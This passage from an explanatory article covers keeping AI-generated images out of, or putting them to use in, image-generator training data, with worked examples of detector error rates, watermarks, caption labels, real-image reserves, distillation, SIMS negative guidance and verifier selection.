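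The last stage, reinforcement learning, uses the detector again. Its score is part of the reward, which is higher for images it rates as more likely to be real. This may produce more natural skin and fabric, or it may only teach the generator to avoid the cues the detector relies on. Either way, the same detector will probably miss more of this generator's images in a later crawl.

### What a detector leaves behind

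Take 1,000 images from a crawl in which 10 per cent are generated. The detector catches 90 per cent of the generated images and wrongly removes 5 per cent of the real ones. Of the 100 generated images, 10 remain, and of the 900 real images, 855 remain. The generated share falls to

$$\frac{10}{10+855}\approx1.2\%$$

The filter removed 135 images, a third of them real. In a collection of 1.2 billion images, the remaining 1.2 per cent would be about 14 million.

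The share of generated images left after filtering depends on the starting share. If half of 1,000 pictures of a newly opened building are generated, the same detector leaves 50 generated and 475 real images, so 9.5 per cent of the remaining images are generated.

Published tests show that the figures of 90 and 5 per cent are optimistic for some kinds of image. In *TextFake*, Zhang, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on 10,000 real and 10,000 generated images containing text, such as screenshots, news pages and documents. They matched the real and generated images by topic and scene type, removed the metadata and saved every file in the same format, so that detectors couldn't rely on irrelevant differences. No detector reached 80 per cent overall accuracy.

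The table applies the error rates measured for three of the detectors to the crawl of 100 generated and 900 real images. GAPL had the best overall accuracy, DFFreq looks for traces in an image's frequencies, and GPT-5.4 is a general vision-language model that answered a direct question about each image.

| Detector | Generated images caught | Real images wrongly removed | Generated share afterwards | Real images lost |
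|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Invented example | 90% | 5% | 1.2% | 45 |
| GAPL | 76.2% | 17.5% | 3.1% | 158 |
| DFFreq | 32.5% | 0.4% | 7.0% | 4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 37.8% | 2.6% | 6.6% | 23 |

DFFreq rejects almost no real images because it accepts nearly everything. GAPL removes far more of the generated images but also rejects about one real image in six. With any detector, a developer can reduce one kind of error by changing the score at which it rejects an image, but this increases the other kind. Reducing both requires a better detector.

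Text in an image seems to hide the traces that many detectors look for. Zhang, Miao and colleagues compared images that all came from GPT Image 2, and found that one frequency-based detector's hit rate was 63.5 percentage points higher for natural scenes without text than for images with text.

Images from new generators are hard to detect even without text. Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2026) collected 124,000 images from 40 recent generators and 3,100 real images for *Test-Time Curriculum for Open-Set AIGC Detection*. Nine existing detectors scored between 47.5 and 77.2 per cent on balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on real and generated images, where guessing gives 50 per cent. The best, DDA, had scored 96.3 per cent on another test with ten generators, including FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5.

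Their own method updates a detector on new, unlabelled images. The detector first labels the images on which its predictions are most confident, then trains on equal numbers of those it labelled real and those it labelled generated. It repeats this three times with progressively looser thresholds. On the images from the 40 generators, this raised the starting detector's balanced accuracy from 60.6 to 78.4 per cent, only slightly above DDA. The test contained 40 generated images for each real one. In a crawl with few generated images, more of the training examples labelled generated would actually be real, just as a third of the flagged images are real in the worked example.

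Training detectors on labelled examples from the web helps more reliably. In *Navigating the Challenges of AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild*, Konstantinidou, Papadopoulou and colleagues (2025) retrained four detectors and tested them on 10,000 images gathered from Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn and X. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen generated image higher than a randomly chosen real one. Detectors trained only on laboratory images reached between 55 and 84 per cent on the social-media images. With generated images from Twitter and real ones from a public collection added to the training data, they reached between 78 and 98 per cent.

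Part of this success may come from differences in subject matter between the generated test images, which came from accounts that specialise in AI pictures, and the real ones, which came from verified accounts. These two kinds of account probably post about different things. The researchers also left out screenshots and images with a lot of text, which proved hardest in *TextFake*. Even so, the gain suggests that a developer who keeps collecting fresh examples can have a much better filter than one who downloads a detector and leaves it unchanged.

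The real images a filter removes are unlikely to be a random sample. If a detector treats smooth surfaces as a sign of generation, it will reject retouched portraits, studio photographs and digital paintings more often than snapshots. The next generator is then trained on fewer of them, so a filter meant to preserve the natural distribution can also distort it.

### Marks, labels and a reserve of real images

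Some generators mark their own output, so developers don't have to guess whether those images were generated. OpenAI uses two kinds of mark, Content Credentials and SynthID, according to a help page cited in *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026). Content Credentials are a signed record of an image's origin, stored in the file's metadata. They are lost if a website strips the metadata or someone takes a screenshot. SynthID is an invisible pattern in the pixels, so it can survive some copying and compression, but a crawler needs the matching software to read it.

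Removing marked images discards almost no real ones. If half of the 100 generated images in the example still had a readable mark, removing those would lower the generated share from 10 to 5.3 per cent. The detector with the invented error rates would then reduce it to 0.6 per cent, half the share that would remain if the detector were used alone. A missing mark doesn't show whether an image is real or generated, because most cameras and many generators don't add one.

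Developers can also keep a generated image and label it as generated in its caption. For the rainy market, the caption might begin "AI-generated image". If lanterns appear mainly in pictures with that label, the generator can learn to connect the two, and a prompt without the label should give fewer lanterns. Labelling also does less damage than removal when the detector is wrong. The 45 real photographs in the example would stay in the training set, though wrongly labelled as generated. The ten undetected generated images would look like ordinary photographs in either case.

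There is little evidence that labelling generated images works in practice. In Hu and colleagues' loop, the tag "Synthetic image of" helped about as much as a bare "#", but every image was generated, so the model could not learn how labelled images differed from real ones. A fairer test would train a model on a mix of labelled generated images and real ones, then compare the results of prompts with and without the label.

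A developer can keep a fixed share of the training data real instead of identifying every generated image. The simplest source of real images is an archive that predates the wide use of text-to-image generators. Another source is licensed photographs whose makers can vouch for them, which can also cover recent subjects. Fresh real data limits how far errors build up over successive rounds of training, as the theory of retraining loops predicts, and an archive at least keeps old subjects from disappearing.

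Suppose the reserve makes up 20 per cent of a collection, and the developer draws half of each training batch from it. If 1.2 per cent of the other images are generated, generated images make up only 0.6 per cent of the training batches. But each reserve image appears four times as often as any other image, so the model is more likely to copy reserve images if the reserve is small. A reserve from 2021 also can't show a building that opened in 2025, so the guarantee has to apply to individual subjects as well as to the total.

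### Learning from a stronger model

Many developers who filter generated images out of their crawls deliberately add others to their training data. Wu and colleagues list synthetic data distillation, in which a model learns from another model's output, among the main drivers of recent progress in image generation. ShareGPT-4o-Image and Echo-4o, for example, supply images from OpenAI's GPT-4o for training other generators.

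Training a small generator on a teacher model's images differs from a closed loop because the teacher has learned from other data and other human feedback. If the small generator puts two red umbrellas to the left of a fish stall in 20 per cent of its attempts, and the teacher does so in 80 per cent, the teacher's images contain information about "left of" that the small generator's own images lack. The developer can also choose prompts for combinations that a web crawl seldom contains. Each image comes with the prompt that produced it, which is usually a better description than alt text.

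The student learns the teacher's biases along with its skills. If the teacher gives every rainy market a golden light, its images contain nothing to distinguish that light from what the prompt requested. When many developers use the same teacher, their generators may also become more alike, as Wei and colleagues' theory predicts for models that exchange generated data.

For rare styles, LongCat uses a much weaker kind of teacher, a generator adapted to a few real examples, which supply the new information. A thousand images generated from ten pictures of an unusual style can show the style with many subjects, but not how it varied beyond those ten pictures. This may be one reason to keep the share of such images low.

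### A model's own images as a negative example

Generated images can also show a model what to avoid. Alemohammad, Humayun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data*, developed a method called SIMS that works in four steps:

1. Train a base model on real images.
2. Generate roughly as many images as the real set contains.
3. Train a copy of the base model further, using only the generated images.
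4. When drawing new images, combine the predictions of the two models so that the result moves away from the copy.

If $s_r$ is the prediction of the base model and $s_s$ that of the copy, the combined prediction is

$$s=s_r-\omega(s_s-s_r)$$

This has the same form as guidance, except that the direction comes from a worse model instead of an empty prompt. An example with single numbers in place of the predictions shows why it can help. If the correct value is 10, the base model gives 9, and the copy repeats the error and gives 8, then $\omega=1$ gives $9-(8-9)=10$. With $\omega=3$, the result is 12, which is too high. If the copy's error went in another direction, subtracting it wouldn't bring the result closer to 10.

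The clearest test used ImageNet photographs at 512 by 512 pixels. The base model had an FID of 2.56. Training it further on 1.5 million of its own images raised the FID to 6.07, whereas using the same images in SIMS lowered it to 1.73. SIMS also improved the FID on three collections of smaller images, including CIFAR-10, where it fell from 1.97 to 1.33. SIMS needs a second network and twice as many calculations for each image, although limiting the correction to some of the drawing steps can reduce the extra calculation.

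The improvement may come more from the contrast with a worse model than from the generated images. Autoguidance, a related method that steers away from a smaller, less trained model, reached an FID of 1.34 on the same ImageNet test, better than SIMS.

Alemohammad and colleagues also ran a retraining loop for 100 rounds on points from a two-dimensional Gaussian instead of images. Every round used the same 1,000 real points plus a batch of generated ones. With 125 generated points per round, ordinary training left the model 1.71 times as far from the true distribution as in the first round. With SIMS, the ratio was 0.996, so the model ended about as close to the true distribution as it was in the first round. With 1,000 generated points per round, the ratio was 6.69 for ordinary training and 1.20 for SIMS.

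*Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* describes SIMS as preventing collapse without outside knowledge. But the training loop kept its real data points, and the reported ratios are the best from several values of $\omega$, judged against the true distribution. A developer would need trustworthy real images to choose $\omega$ in the same way. The experiments also don't show whether SIMS would protect a text-to-image generator over many rounds of training.

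People can also pick out the negative examples. For one stage of training, the LongCat team generated six images for each prompt and had annotators score them from one to five. Images scored four or five became positive examples, those scored one or two became negative examples, and the team discarded those scored three. The generator's mistakes are useful here because someone outside the loop has labelled them as mistakes.

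### What selection adds and what it narrows

A model's output contains only what the model has learned, plus random variation. If it has never learned that real fish stalls use ice, generating a million more pictures of markets can't reveal that. In their review of earlier work, Alemohammad and colleagues name three kinds of outside information that have prevented decline in retraining loops: fresh real data, outside guidance during image generation, and a verifier that oversees which generated images enter the training set.

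A verifier can be a person, an object detector or a vision-language model. If it accepts an image $x$ with probability $v(x)$, the images that remain follow the distribution

$$p'(x)=\frac{p(x)\,v(x)}{\sum_y p(y)\,v(y)}$$

Suppose a generator draws the right number of umbrellas in 40 per cent of its images, and a verifier accepts 95 per cent of the correct images and 10 per cent of the wrong ones. For every 100 images generated, the verifier accepts 38 correct and 6 wrong ones, so 86 per cent of the next training set is correct. The verifier only has to count umbrellas, not draw them. If it accepted correct and wrong images at the same rate, the correct share would stay at 40 per cent.

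Selection can only choose from what the generator produces. If one image in 20 is correct, a batch of eight contains at least one correct image about a third of the time. If the generator never draws a flooded night market, no verifier can select one. The developer then needs a real photograph or a teacher model that can draw the scene. Selection also lets through any mistake the verifier can't detect. For example, a vision-language model that miscounts overlapping umbrellas will accept the same wrong pictures in every round.

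The verifier's preferences also affect qualities that nobody meant to change. Return to the generator whose rainy markets are 60 per cent daytime scenes, 30 per cent dusk and 10 per cent covered halls. A score for beauty accepts 30 per cent of the daytime scenes, 60 per cent of those at dusk and 10 per cent of the covered halls. If each new model reproduces the proportions in its training set, the shares change as follows:

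| | Daytime | Dusk | Covered halls |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original generator | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| After one round | 49% | 49% | 3% |
| After two rounds | 33% | 66% | 0.6% |

Every accepted picture may be attractive and match its prompt, so average quality scores would rise while the covered halls disappeared. Developers sometimes want some of this narrowing. The LongCat team writes that the consistent style of its hand-picked generated images helps the model move quickly towards what people prefer. That consistency also gives the model fewer styles to learn from.

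Choosing images that are far apart, as Shi and colleagues did, counteracts some of the narrowing. Another remedy is to set a quota for each kind of picture. LongCat's experts balance the categories when they select real photographs for fine-tuning, and the Kuaishou team sorts its images by subject and resamples them to even out the numbers. With separate quotas for cityscapes and indoor scenes, covered halls would be more likely to survive filtering by beauty score. A flooded night market would still compete with every other cityscape unless it had its own quota.
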